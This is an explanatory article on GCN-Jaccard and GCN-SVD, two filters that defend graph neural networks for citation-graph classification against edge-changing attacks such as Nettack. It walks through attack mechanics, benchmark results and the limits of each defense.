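# GCN-Jaccard and GCN-SVD: Filtering Graphs to Defend Graph Neural Networks

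## Background: classifying papers in a citation graph, and attacks that change its edges

GCN-Jaccard and GCN-SVD are two methods for defending graph neural networks, which are machine-learning models that classify the nodes of a graph using the edges, or links, between them. Someone who can add or remove a few edges can make such a model misclassify a node of their choice. Both methods clean the graph by altering its edges according to a fixed rule, whether or not anyone has tampered with it, and then train an ordinary model on the result. They date from 2019 and 2020 and were developed largely on small citation graphs, in which the nodes are scientific papers and the edges are citations among them.

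### The task and the model

In a citation graph, each node is a paper and each edge is a citation. Researchers usually ignore the direction of citations, so the graph can be represented by a symmetric adjacency matrix A, whose entry for two papers is 1 if either cites the other and 0 otherwise. Each paper has a feature vector with one entry per word of a fixed vocabulary, which is 1 if the word occurs in the paper and 0 if it does not. These vectors are the rows of the feature matrix X. Each paper also has a label for its topic, such as "neural networks", "theory" or "probabilistic models". The model is given only some of the labels and has to predict the rest.

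Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced the graph convolutional network (GCN), the model that both filters protect, in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. They trained it on 20 labelled papers per topic, about 5% of all papers in the Cora graph. The unlabelled papers are also in the graph during training, with their words and citations visible and only their topics hidden. This setting is called transductive, and it matters for the attacks described below.

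The usual GCN has two layers:

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat{A}XW^{(0)}\right)W^{(1)}\right), \qquad \hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}(A+I)\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$$

Adding the identity matrix I to A gives every node a self-loop, an edge to itself, so that a paper's own words count alongside those of its neighbours. The diagonal matrix D̃ holds each node's degree d, which is its number of neighbours plus one for the self-loop. Symmetric normalisation multiplies A + I on both sides by the inverse square root of D̃, giving the edge between nodes i and j the weight 1/√(dᵢdⱼ). The product ÂX replaces each paper's word vector with a weighted sum over the paper and its neighbours. People call this averaging, although the weights add up to one only in special cases. Training sets the two weight matrices W⁽⁰⁾ and W⁽¹⁾. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and softmax turns the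 final scores into a probability for each topic. Because Â occurs twice, a prediction depends on papers up to two citations away.

The edges make the GCN much more accurate. Without Â in both layers, it would be a multi-layer perceptron, an ordinary neural network that classifies each paper by its own words. Kipf and Welling measured 55.1% accuracy for the perceptron and 81.5% for the GCN on Cora, and 46.5% and 70.3% on Citeseer, a second citation graph. An attacker who changes edges can reduce this advantage, and a strong enough attack can make the GCN less accurate than the perceptron. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats the perceptron's accuracy as the point below which discarding the whole graph is the better defense.

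### What one added edge does

Suppose a paper v has three neighbours, each of which also has three. Every d is then 4, and every weight is 1/√(4·4) = 1/4. Suppose also that v and its neighbours all contain the word "bayesian" and none contains "robots". After one averaging step, v's entry for "bayesian" is 4 × 1/4 = 1 and its entry for "robots" is 0.

Now an attacker adds an edge between v and another paper, u, which already has three neighbours and contains "robots" but not "bayesian". This raises d to 5 for both v and u. The weight of v on itself falls to 1/5, the weight of each old neighbour falls to 1/√(5·4) ≈ 0.224, and u gets a weight of 1/√(5·5) = 1/5. The entry for "bayesian" becomes 0.2 + 3 × 0.224 ≈ 0.87, and the entry for "robots" rises from 0 to 0.20.

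The same happens to every other word in u. *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which proposed GCN-Jaccard, points out that this is why attackers prefer changing edges to changing words. One edge changes all the entries of the vector, while one altered word changes a single entry, which the other neighbours can easily outweigh.

How far v moves depends on how many neighbours it had. Repeating the calculation for other degrees, with every paper involved starting from the same number of neighbours, gives:

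| Neighbours of each paper before the attack | "bayesian" in v after one added edge | "robots" in v after one added edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 0.98 | 0.03 |

A paper with a single neighbour takes on about ten times as much foreign vocabulary from one false citation as a paper with thirty. The attack also works slightly better when u has few neighbours. If u had started with one neighbour instead of three, its weight in the worked example would have been 1/√(5·3) ≈ 0.26.

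In experiments, Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the number of edge changes needed to flip one node's prediction usually grows in proportion to the node's degree. High-degree nodes are therefore safe only from an attacker whose limit on changes does not grow with degree. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) allowed as many changes as the target had neighbours, plus two. Under that limit, 0.3% of targets with one to five neighbours were still classified correctly, and only 5% of those with a hundred or more.

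Averaging over neighbours helps because papers tend to cite papers on their own topic. Homophily measures this tendency as the share of edges that join two nodes of the same class. Mujkanovic and colleagues report a homophily of 0.804 for a graph with the dimensions of Cora and 0.736 for Citeseer. These values are high, but about a fifth of the genuine citations in the first graph and over a quarter in the second still link papers on different topics. Such a citation is therefore no proof of an attack, and a defense that knew every paper's topic and deleted all these edges would remove nearly a thousand genuine citations from either graph.

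### The vocabulary of attacks

These attacks change the graph but not the learning procedure. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the graph after the model has learned its weights from clean data. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the graph before training, so the model learns from the tampered version. Zügner and colleagues argue that poisoning is more realistic for this task, because the papers to be classified are already part of the training graph and the model has to be retrained when the graph changes. Poisoning is also harder for the attacker, because each candidate edge changes the weights that training produces. A common workaround is to compute the edges using a model trained on the clean graph, then retrain on the altered graph.

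A local attack aims to change the prediction for one target node. The best-known example is Nettack, introduced by Zügner and colleagues, and *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) still reports results for it. A global attack makes one set of changes to lower accuracy over the whole test set. Many papers call local attacks "targeted", which can be confusing. *DeepRobust* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020), the manual of a widely used software library for attacks and defenses, defines a targeted attack as one that forces a particular wrong label, but later uses the term for graph attacks aimed at a single node, whatever wrong label results.

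The budget is the number of edges the attacker may add or delete. Zügner and colleagues also count altered words against it, but most later work on defenses considers only edges. For local attacks, researchers often set the budget as a percentage of the target's degree. At 70%, an attacker targeting a node with ten neighbours may change seven edges. For global attacks, they set it as a percentage of all edges, so a 5% budget on a graph with 5,069 edges allows 253 changes.

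A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker knows, wants and may change, separate from the algorithm the attacker runs. Two papers that both study "edge attacks under a budget" can therefore assume different attackers. Zügner and colleagues assume an attacker who by default knows the full graph, but who can modify only certain nodes and must not noticeably alter the overall degree distribution. Mujkanovic and colleagues drop both restrictions and assume white-box access, so the attacker also knows the model, its weights and any defense in place.

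Attacks also differ in whether they take the defense into account. A fixed attack is computed without regard to the defense, usually against a plain GCN, and then applied to the defended model. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense. Any successful attack gives an upper bound on a model's robustness, and a stronger attack lowers that bound. A failed attack is little evidence of robustness unless it was a serious attempt to break that particular model. Mujkanovic and colleagues argue that fixed attacks show only how well a defense suppresses "a narrow subset of input perturbations", but they grant that these attacks have some practical relevance because a real adversary is unlikely to know everything about the model and the data.

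### The benchmark graphs, and a warning about their names

Most of the evidence on the two filters comes from four small graphs. Cora, Cora-ML and Citeseer are citation graphs. PolBlogs is a graph of political blogs and the links between them, and its blogs fall into two classes. Many experiments use only a graph's largest connected component, which is the largest set of nodes where every node can be reached from every other by following edges. *All You Need Is Low (Rank)* (Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues, 2020), which proposed GCN-SVD, reports the size of this component for three of the graphs.

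| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Word features | Largest component (nodes / edges) | Homophily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 1,433 | 2,485 / 5,069 | 0.804 |
| Cora-ML | 2,995 | 8,416 | not stated | 2,810 / 7,981 | not stated |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 3,703 | 2,110 / 3,757 | 0.736 |
| PolBlogs | 1,490 | 19,025 | none | 1,222 / 16,714 | not stated |

The full sizes of Cora and Citeseer come from Kipf and Welling, and those of the other two graphs come from Entezari and colleagues. The size of Cora's largest component and the homophily figures, which are for the largest components, come from Mujkanovic and colleagues. Sources disagree slightly on Citeseer. Entezari and colleagues count 3,312 nodes in the full graph, and Mujkanovic and colleagues count 3,668 edges in its largest component.

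Cora and Cora-ML are different graphs, but papers use the names inconsistently. Wu and colleagues say that they tested GCN-Jaccard on "CORA-ML", but the graph they describe has 2,708 nodes, 5,429 edges and 1,433 features, which are the dimensions of Cora. Mujkanovic and colleagues also write "Cora ML" for a graph of 2,485 nodes with the same 1,433 features, evidently the largest component of Cora. Entezari and colleagues use the other graph, Cora-ML, whose largest component has 2,810 nodes. Zügner and colleagues use it too, but shorten its name to "Cora" when they report results. Li and colleagues avoid the confusion by listing Cora and Cora-ML as separate datasets.

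In the largest component of Cora-ML, a paper has 5.7 neighbours on average, against 4.1 in that of Cora, so one added edge affects a typical Cora-ML paper less. Readers can compare accuracies under attack that two papers report on "Cora-ML" only after checking the node counts to confirm that both used the same graph. Differences in the target nodes, training labels and attack budget also affect the comparison.

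Nodes in PolBlogs have 27 neighbours on average, so a budget tied to degree allows far more changes per target than on the citation graphs. PolBlogs also has no node features. Wu and colleagues used an identity matrix instead, which gives each blog a single feature that no other blog has. A GCN can run on that input, but a defense that compares the features of neighbouring nodes can't use it, because all pairs of blogs are equally dissimilar.

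### The two filters

GCN-Jaccard deletes every edge between two papers whose word overlap is too low, then trains a GCN on the remaining graph. It measures overlap by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words both papers contain divided by the number that at least one contains. GCN-SVD trains a GCN on a low-rank approximation of the adjacency matrix, which keeps only the matrix's few strongest components.

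Wu and colleagues examined edges changed by several existing attacks, while Entezari and colleagues examined edges changed by Nettack alone. Both groups looked for what distinguished those edges and based their filters on it. A rule found this way may rely on something that any attacker with a given budget would have to do, or on a tendency of the attacks examined, which an attacker who knows the rule can avoid without weakening the attack much. The attacks each filter can defend against depend on which of these its rule relies on.

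## How Nettack chooses its edges and what traces that leaves

Nettack is an algorithm for local attacks. Given a target paper v that a GCN classifies correctly, it looks for a few edge and word changes after which a retrained GCN will assign v to another topic. Zügner and colleagues express this aim as a maximisation. Among all altered graphs within the budget, the attacker wants the one with the largest value of

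$$\max_{c\neq c_{old}} \ln Z^*_{v,c} - \ln Z^*_{v,c_{old}}$$

where c_old is v's correct topic and Z* contains the probabilities from a GCN trained on the altered graph. An exact solution would require training one GCN per altered graph. For a Cora-ML paper with five neighbours and a budget of seven changes, there are over 10²⁰ sets of seven edge changes at that paper alone. Nettack avoids this by attacking a simpler model whose weights stay fixed, and by making one change at a time.

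### The surrogate model and its loss

The simpler model is called a surrogate because the attacker computes the attack on it instead of on the real GCN. Zügner and colleagues remove the ReLU step from the two-layer GCN, which lets the two weight matrices merge into a single matrix W:

$$Z' = \mathrm{softmax}(\hat{A}^2XW)$$

They train this model once, on the clean graph, and then leave W unchanged. The softmax divides every topic's score for v by the same number, which cancels out when one log-probability is subtracted from another. This leaves the surrogate loss

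$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max_{c\neq c_{old}} [\hat{A}^2XW]_{v,c} - [\hat{A}^2XW]_{v,c_{old}}$$

The loss is the score of the best-scoring wrong topic minus the score of the correct one, so it is positive when the surrogate misclassifies v. The product XW gives each paper a score for each topic by adding up fixed weights for the words it contains. Multiplying by Â² mixes the scores of papers up to two citations apart. Changing an edge does not change XW, so Nettack only has to compute how v's row of Â² changes.

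### The greedy loop

Nettack repeats the following steps:

1. List every edge that the attacker may add or delete, and every word that the attacker may insert or remove.
2. Calculate the surrogate loss that would result from each of these changes on its own.
3. Make the change with the highest resulting loss.
4. Return to step 1 with the altered graph, until the budget runs out.

The loop is greedy: it makes the best single change at each step and never revises an earlier choice. It also continues after the surrogate's prediction has flipped. On Cora-ML, flipping the prediction took about three changes on average when Nettack could alter both edges and words. The usual budget is the target's degree plus two, which is between seven and eight changes for an average Cora-ML paper. For many targets, this leaves room for edges that score well below the best.

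Step 2 is exact for the surrogate. Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each entry of Â² in constant time after an edge flip, so they could score thousands of candidates without recomputing the matrix. A gradient method estimates the effect of flipping a whole edge from the slope of the loss at the current graph. When Zügner and colleagues compared these estimates with the actual changes in loss, some had the wrong sign.

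To test the attack, they retrained a GCN on each altered graph and counted the targets it still classified correctly. Their random baseline links the target to randomly chosen nodes of other classes.

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| Nettack, direct | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| Gradient method, direct | 3% | 7% | 41% |
| Random nodes of other classes | 61% | 60% | 36% |
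| Nettack, influence | 67% | 62% | 86% |

On the citation graphs, linking a paper to random papers on other topics is a weak attack. Most of Nettack's success there comes from its choice of papers within those topics and from any words it changes.

### Direct and influence attacks

In a direct attack, the attacker can modify only the target node v, so every changed edge has v at one end. Zügner and colleagues give the example of buying followers. In an influence attack, the attacker can modify certain other nodes but not v. Their example is hijacking the accounts of the target's friends.

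In the influence attacks, the attacker controls five randomly chosen neighbours of the target v. A false citation at one of these neighbours affects v only through the second averaging step, with a smaller weight. This explains much of the difference between 1% and 67% in the table. Influence attacks also require more knowledge of the graph. Direct attacks still did considerable damage when Nettack had access to only 10% of Cora-ML around the target, while influence attacks needed about 75%.

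### The two constraints

Zügner and colleagues wanted changes that someone inspecting the graph would not notice. They argued that limiting the number of changes can't ensure this on its own, so they added one test for edges and another for words.

The edge test compares the degree distributions before and after the attack. It assumes that the number of nodes with degree d falls roughly as d^(−α), a power law, and estimates the exponent as

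$$\alpha \approx 1 + n\left[\sum_i \ln\frac{d_i}{d_{min}-\tfrac12}\right]^{-1}$$

where the sum runs over the n nodes with at least d_min neighbours. The test fits one exponent to the original graph, one to the altered graph and one to both sets of degrees combined. It then calculates

$$\Lambda = 2\,\ell_{original} + 2\,\ell_{altered} - 2\,\ell_{combined}$$

where ℓ is the log-likelihood of the degrees under the fitted exponent. If one exponent fits both graphs well, Λ is close to zero. Nettack accepts an edge change only if Λ stays below about 0.004, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.95 instead of the usual 0.05. Two independent samples from the same power law would fail 95% of the time. An altered graph can pass because it keeps nearly all of the original degrees.

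Zügner and colleagues later corrected a sign in the printed formula for ℓ. Their project page dates the fix to December 2021 and mentions both the paper and the code, so experiments with older code may have used a slightly different test.

The test rules out sets of changes that shift the degree distribution of the whole graph. Without it, the distribution drifted further from the original as the attack made more changes. But the test does not protect individual nodes, because Λ depends on the degrees only through n and the sum of their logarithms. If a target goes from 10 neighbours to 22, it adds only ln 2.2 ≈ 0.79 to a sum over the whole graph. The test also ignores words and topics, so a citation between two unrelated papers passes as easily as one between two similar papers with the same degrees.

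The word test uses a second graph, in which the nodes are words and an edge joins two words that occur together in at least one paper. Suppose the attacker wants to insert word i into a paper containing the set of words S. Nettack considers a walk that starts at a random word in S and takes one random step. It allows the insertion if the probability of reaching i is more than half of the highest value that any word could have:

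$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}\frac{E_{ij}}{d_j} > \frac12\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}\frac{1}{d_j}$$

Here E_ij is 1 if words i and j have occurred together and 0 otherwise, and d_j is the number of words that j has occurred with. If a paper contains "bayesian", "inference" and "approach", which have occurred with 50, 100 and 1,000 other words, the threshold is half of (0.02 + 0.01 + 0.001)/3, or about 0.0052. A word that has occurred only with "bayesian" scores 0.0067 and passes. A word that has occurred with both "inference" and "approach" scores 0.0037 and fails, because common words add little to the score. Removing a word is always allowed, since it creates no new combination.

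Without this test, Nettack inserted "david" into papers on neural networks and "chemical" into papers on probabilistic models, although no paper in the respective class contained the word. With the test, its insertions into neural-network papers included "bayesian" and "probabilistic", which already appeared in 28 and 25 papers in that class. The test does not affect attacks that change only edges.

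### Why the added neighbours have different words

A paper's margin, m, is its topic score for the attacker's preferred wrong topic minus its score for v's correct topic. The margin is a sum over the paper's words. Words typical of the wrong topic raise it, words typical of the correct topic lower it, and words equally common in both contribute almost nothing. A correctly classified target usually has many words typical of the correct topic, as do most of its neighbours.

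Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2021), in *DeepInsight*, expanded the surrogate loss into a sum over papers, which makes it possible to see what one added edge contributes. If v and u have no neighbours in common, a new edge between them adds

$$\frac{m_u}{\sqrt{d_vd_u}}\left(\frac1{d_v}+\frac1{d_u}\right) + \sum_{w}\frac{m_w}{d_u\sqrt{d_vd_w}} + \frac{m_v}{d_vd_u}$$

where w runs over u's other neighbours and every d includes the self-loop and the new edge. The first term comes from u's words, the second from the words of u's neighbours, and the third from v's own words, which return to it through u. The new edge also reduces the weight of v's old neighbours, but by the same amount whichever paper the attacker chooses.

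Nettack therefore prefers a paper u with a high margin, meaning one with many words typical of another topic and few typical of v's. Such a paper tends to share few words with v, and GCN-Jaccard relies on this trace. But the low overlap is a side effect. The loss does not measure overlap, and sharing many neutral words with v hardly changes u's score.

*Graph Information Bottleneck* (2020), which tested a different defense, counts the changes Nettack made to three citation graphs, Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. At least 83.4% of the edge changes were additions. Of the added edges, 100% on Cora, 99.3% on Pubmed and 98.5% on Citeseer joined papers of different classes, while about a fifth of Cora's genuine citations do. If Cora's seven classes were equally large, about 86% of random pairs of papers would differ in class, so most of the contrast with genuine citations would appear even if the attacker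 added edges at random.

The averaging also helps explain why Nettack tends to add edges rather than delete them. In the earlier example of a paper with three similar neighbours, deleting one genuine citation would lower the entry for "bayesian" only to 0.91 and leave "robots" at 0, whereas adding the false citation lowers "bayesian" to 0.87. There are also only three edges to delete from such a paper, compared with thousands that could be added.

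Any attacker who wants to flip a GCN's prediction by adding edges at v, without relying on changes to the trained weights, has to bring in scores that favour another topic. Those scores can come from u's neighbours instead of u itself. In principle, an attacker could connect v to a paper whose words resemble v's but whose own neighbours belong to other topics, though homophily makes such papers less common. Nettack's further preference for the most extreme vocabulary comes from its greedy selection, which takes the highest-scoring edge even when a lower-scoring one would be enough.

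### Why many of them have few citations

Zhu and colleagues also inferred from their expanded loss that Nettack should tend to choose new neighbours of low degree and to increase the number of neighbours that v shares with other papers, though these two preferences can conflict. The table below gives the formula's weights for a target that had three neighbours before the attack, assuming that each of u's neighbours also has three.

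| Neighbours of u before the attack | Weight on u | Combined weight on u's neighbours | Weight on v, returning through u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 30 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

A paper with one neighbour has about seven times as much weight of its own as a paper with thirty. But the combined weight of u and its neighbours barely changes (0.21, 0.21 and 0.23), so a low degree would bring no advantage if they all had the same margin. A low degree helps because it concentrates the weight on a single paper. Among thousands of candidates, it is easier to find one paper with an extreme vocabulary than one with thirty such neighbours.

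Other attacks leave a similar trace. *GUARD* (2022), which proposed a different defense, examined three attacks that use a surrogate's gradients (SGA, FGA and IG-FGSM) and found that most of the nodes they linked to targets had a degree of two or less. The attacks also repeatedly chose the same nodes for different targets. This may be because u's margin and degree in the formula don't depend on the target, so targets with the same pair of topics produce similar rankings.

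This trace depends on the model under attack and on how the attacker searches. *Structack* (2021) derives from the GCN's standard degree normalisation, which these attacks share, that low-degree neighbours have more influence. VIKING, an attack on network embeddings described in *Adversarial Attack on Network Embeddings via Supervised Network Poisoning* (2021), used nodes of low, medium and high degree on Cora. Its edges had almost the same betweenness (the share of shortest paths that run through an edge) as genuine ones. *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found that changed edges had higher average betweenness in a comparison that included Nettack. This is compatible with a preference for low-degree neighbours, because a false citation between two topics can create a shortcut whatever the degree of the papers it joins.

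Attacks with the same goal can leave different structural traces. Zhu and colleagues trained classifiers to detect attacked samples from 17 structural attributes, such as degree and clustering. Using only the most informative attribute, the classifiers reached an accuracy above 0.75 for Nettack and as high as 0.98 for GradArgmax, a gradient attack that also targets a single node. The classifiers also distinguished samples produced by Nettack, GradArgmax and the global attack Metattack, with an area under the curve above 0.92 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

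### Why the changes form a star

In a direct attack, all changed edges meet at v, so the difference between the altered and original adjacency matrices, δA, is zero outside v's row and column. If the attacker changes n edges, δA has only two non-zero singular values, both equal to √n, whether the changes are additions, deletions or a mixture. Entezari and colleagues apply this to Nettack's budget and get a leading singular value of √(d + 2), where d is the target's number of neighbours. For a target with ten neighbours, that is √12 ≈ 3.5. They expected such a small disturbance to appear mainly among the graph's small singular values, which GCN-SVD discards.

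The changed edges form an exact star because the attacker is restricted to the target's own edges. An influence attack through five neighbours produces up to five overlapping stars, and a global attack has no single target at the centre. A local attacker has good reason to keep to the star because direct edges are much more effective, but its goal doesn't require this.

Any n edge changes, however they are arranged, give a δA whose largest singular value is at most √(2n). This limit is about 4.9 for a local attacker with a budget of twelve changes and about 22.5 for a global attacker who may change 253 edges.

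The degree test may influence which of the graph's components a change affects, which the size of the change does not determine. Entezari and colleagues modified Nettack's changes to reach the leading components, and found that the degree distribution then differed detectably from the original. When they adjusted the attack to preserve the distribution, its effect moved back to the trailing components. Mujkanovic and colleagues assume attackers who don't have to pass a degree test, so those attackers don't face this restriction.

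## GCN-Jaccard: deleting edges between papers that share no words

Nettack tends to link its target to papers with a very different vocabulary, and GCN-Jaccard deletes such links. Before turning to word overlap, Wu and colleagues tried to repair the attacked graph by training the edge weights along with the rest of the GCN.

### An experiment with trainable edge weights

In an ordinary GCN, an edge's weight depends only on the degrees of the two papers it connects, so training can't change it. Wu and colleagues argued that existing attacks succeed because the new model trains directly on the graph the attacker prepared. If training could change the edge weights, the graph might end up different from the attacker's version.

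They tested the idea on one paper in Cora, which they call "CORA-ML". They picked the correctly classified paper with the highest score for its true topic and attacked it with Nettack. A GCN trained on the altered graph assigned it a wrong topic with a confidence of 0.998. They then retrained the GCN, changing only the edge weights from fixed to adjustable and starting them at their values in the attacked graph. The retrained GCN assigned the correct topic with a confidence of 0.912.

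To see why, they compared the weight learned for each of the target's edges with the word overlap between the two papers it joins. Before the attack, the target shared at least one word with every neighbour, so the attack had added every edge without a shared word. Most of the edges with little or no overlap had learned low weights.

A single target is weak evidence, and this one was favourable because the GCN's prediction for it had been so confident beforehand. Wu and colleagues do not say whether the target's topic was among the training labels. Training only rewards correct predictions for labelled papers, so it adjusts an edge only if that edge affects the prediction for a labelled paper. If the target was labelled, training directly rewarded the correct prediction for it.

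Wu and colleagues did not develop the trainable weights further, because one extra parameter per edge could make the model less accurate and harder to run on large graphs. They thought a fixed rule might work as well. If training mostly lowers the weights of edges between dissimilar papers, one can delete those edges beforehand.

### Measuring word overlap

For two papers u and v, let M₁₁ be the number of words that both contain, M₁₀ the number that only u contains, and M₀₁ the number that only v contains. Their Jaccard similarity is

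$$J_{u,v} = \frac{M_{11}}{M_{01}+M_{10}+M_{11}}$$

The Jaccard similarity is 0 if the papers share no words and 1 if they contain exactly the same words. The formula leaves out words that neither paper contains, which matters because most words are absent from most papers. Suppose u and v each contain 18 of the 1,433 words in Cora's vocabulary, which is about the average. If they have no words in common, they still agree on 1,397 entries, or 97.5%. One shared word raises that agreement only to 97.6%, but raises the Jaccard similarity from 0 to 0.029.

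Wu and colleagues used this measure to compare neighbourhoods before and after an attack. They took the papers that a GCN classified correctly with a probability of at least 0.8 and attacked them with FGSM (the fast gradient sign method), which uses the gradient of the model's loss to choose which edges to change. Their histograms show many more neighbours with low similarity after the attack. Papers that a GCN classifies so confidently probably had unusually similar neighbours before the attack, so the change may be smaller for other targets.

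Nettack's changes followed the same pattern. Wu and colleagues give the example of node 200 in Cora, which has three neighbours. Nettack could change both edges and words, but it changed only three edges. It deleted the citation between nodes 200 and 1582, which have a similarity of 0.113, and added citations linking node 200 to nodes 1762 and 350, which share no words with it.

### The filter

GCN-Jaccard consists of four steps:

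1. Choose a threshold. Wu and colleagues used 0 in their defense experiments.
2. Calculate the Jaccard similarity of the two papers at the ends of each edge.
3. Delete every edge whose similarity is at or below the threshold.
4. Train a GCN on the remaining graph as usual.

The words "at or below" in step 3 matter because Jaccard similarity is never negative. With a threshold of 0, a program that deletes only edges with similarity below 0 deletes nothing.

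The filter makes one pass over the edges, so its running time is proportional to the number of edges. On Cora it compares 5,429 pairs of papers out of about 3.7 million possible pairs. The comparisons are independent, so they can run in parallel. In an unoptimised Python implementation, the filter added 7.52 seconds to the training time on Cora and 3.79 seconds on Citeseer.

The filter checks only existing edges, so it can't restore a citation that an attacker has deleted. With a threshold of 0, it would remove both false citations from node 200, but the link to node 1582 would stay missing. The missing link matters little if the remaining neighbours are on the right topic.

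The filter also deletes genuine citations between papers that share no words. Wu and colleagues argue that a clean graph contains few such citations and that losing them does little harm. In their tests, accuracy on clean graphs hardly changed. They expect some predictions to improve, because averaging a paper's features with those of a very different paper can obscure what distinguishes it. They contrast their method with an earlier defense that dropped edges during training without regard to similarity and reduced the success of attacks only slightly.

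### How little overlap an edge needs

The next table applies the filter to two papers with 18 words each.

| Words in common | Jaccard similarity | Threshold 0 | Threshold 0.03 | Threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0/36 = 0 | deleted | deleted | deleted |
| 1 | 1/35 ≈ 0.029 | kept | deleted | deleted |
| 2 | 2/34 ≈ 0.059 | kept | kept | deleted |
| 3 | 3/33 ≈ 0.091 | kept | kept | deleted |
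| 4 | 4/32 = 0.125 | kept | kept | kept |

With a threshold of 0, any one shared word is enough to keep an edge. "Approach", which papers on any topic may contain, counts as much as "bayesian".

Many unrelated papers share a word by chance. If every word in Cora's vocabulary were equally common, two randomly chosen papers of 18 words would have at least one in common about 20% of the time. The actual chance is higher because some words are much more common than others. Even at 20%, a target in Cora's largest component would share a word with about 500 of its possible neighbours.

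### The defense experiment

Wu and colleagues tested the filter against FGSM, Nettack, JSMA and IG-JSMA. JSMA (the Jacobian-based saliency map approach) uses the gradient of the probability that the model gives to its predicted topic to choose which changes to make. IG-JSMA is their improved version of JSMA.

The improvement addresses a problem with gradients, which give unreliable estimates of the effect of adding or deleting a whole edge. Wu and colleagues give the example of the ReLU function. Its slope at 0 is 0, which suggests that changing the input would have no effect, but the output rises by 1 when the input goes from 0 to 1. IG-JSMA therefore uses integrated gradients, which add up the slopes at several points along a path. The path runs from an empty graph to the current one for deletions, and between the current graph and one in which every pair of nodes has an edge for additions.

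JSMA attacked 100 randomly chosen targets per graph and left 4% of them correctly classified on Cora, 6% on Citeseer and 4% on PolBlogs. IG-JSMA left 0%, 1% and 1%, respectively.

To test the defense, Wu and colleagues chose 40 target papers from each of two datasets, Cora and Citeseer: the ten with the highest prediction scores, the ten with the lowest, and twenty at random. They used 10% of the papers for training and another 10% for validation. After each attack, they retrained the GCN on the altered graph, once without the filter and once with it. The table gives the share of targets that the retrained model classified correctly.

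| Attack | Cora, no filter | Cora, filter | Citeseer, no filter | Citeseer, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.025 | 0.625 | 0.025 | 0.825 |
| JSMA | 0 | 0.775 | 0.05 | 0.775 |
| Nettack | 0.025 | 0.600 | 0.025 | 0.775 |
| IG-JSMA | 0 | 0.750 | 0.025 | 0.800 |

The improvement is large in every row. Under Nettack, the number of correctly classified targets rose from 1 to 24 on Cora and from 1 to 31 on Citeseer. The differences between attacks are less reliable, because each target accounts for 2.5 percentage points of accuracy. For example, the filter's results on Cora under FGSM and Nettack differ by one target.

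Wu and colleagues also measured the correct topic's lead, which is its probability minus the highest probability of any wrong topic. On Cora, the average lead was 0.693 before any attack, −0.839 after Nettack, and 0.242 after Nettack with the filter. On Citeseer, the values were 0.636, −0.787 and 0.421. By this measure, the filter undid about 70% of the damage on Cora and 85% on Citeseer.

Between 7 and 16 of the 40 targets remained misclassified, depending on the graph and the attack. Wu and colleagues describe these as "a few nodes" and add that the model was much less confident about them, since the average lead had risen. But most of that rise could come from the targets that the filter corrected, so we can't tell from the average alone how confident the model was about the others. They also don't examine why the filter failed for these papers. Some of the false neighbours may have shared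 a word with the target, and some targets may have lost real citations, which the filter could not restore.

The experiment also lacks a comparison with a model that ignores citations. Kipf and Welling's perceptron classified 55.1% of Cora's test papers correctly from their words alone, using fewer training labels. The 60% on Cora may therefore be no better than discarding the graph, although the two figures are not directly comparable because the targets and training data differ. The result on Citeseer, where the perceptron reached 46.5%, looks stronger.

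### Is the defense "attack-independent"?

Wu and colleagues took these results as a sign that all the attacks search for similar edges and that the defense is therefore at least partly "attack-independent". Their evidence supports the first claim for the attacks they tried, because four different searches led to edges that the same simple rule could remove.

These searches were similar, though. FGSM, JSMA and IG-JSMA all follow gradients of a plain GCN, and Nettack uses a linear version of the same model. All four were also fixed attacks, with nothing to make them avoid papers that share no word with the target. Testing more fixed attacks would show how common the trace is among attacks on an undefended GCN, but not what an attacker who knows the rule can do.

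Such an attacker would not need a new algorithm. Knowing that the filter uses a threshold of 0, they could remove the papers without a shared word from Nettack's list of candidates and run the rest of the algorithm unchanged. This would remove some of the highest-scoring candidates, and the defense helps only as much as losing them weakens the attack, which the experiment did not measure. An attacker who can also change words could protect a false edge between u and v by inserting one of u's words into v, which takes one more change.

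Mujkanovic and colleagues see this as a common pitfall of defenses based on the traces left by existing attacks, often just one attack. Wu and colleagues examined more than one, so they are less likely to have picked up a quirk of a single algorithm. *Talos* (2024), which proposes another defense, criticizes existing methods more broadly for relying heavily on empirical observations and lacking theoretical analysis.

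GCN-Jaccard lacks an argument that a harmful edge must have low word overlap. The expansion of Nettack's loss suggests that it doesn't have to, because a shared word that is equally common in both topics hardly changes the damage the edge does but lets it pass the filter.

### Choosing a higher threshold

A natural response is to require more word overlap before keeping an edge. DeepRobust, the software library described by Li and colleagues, lets users set the threshold when they train the model. Its *Introduction to Graph Defense with Examples* uses a threshold of 0.03 on Cora. That example tests the defense against Metattack, a global attack, although Wu and colleagues developed the filter for local attacks.

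At a threshold of 0.03, whether one shared word is enough to keep an edge between typical Cora papers can depend on a small difference in length. Two 18-word papers with one word in common contain 35 different words in total, and the filter deletes their edge because 1/35 is below 0.03. If each had 17 words, they would contain 33 different words, and the filter would keep the edge because 1/33 is just above 0.03.

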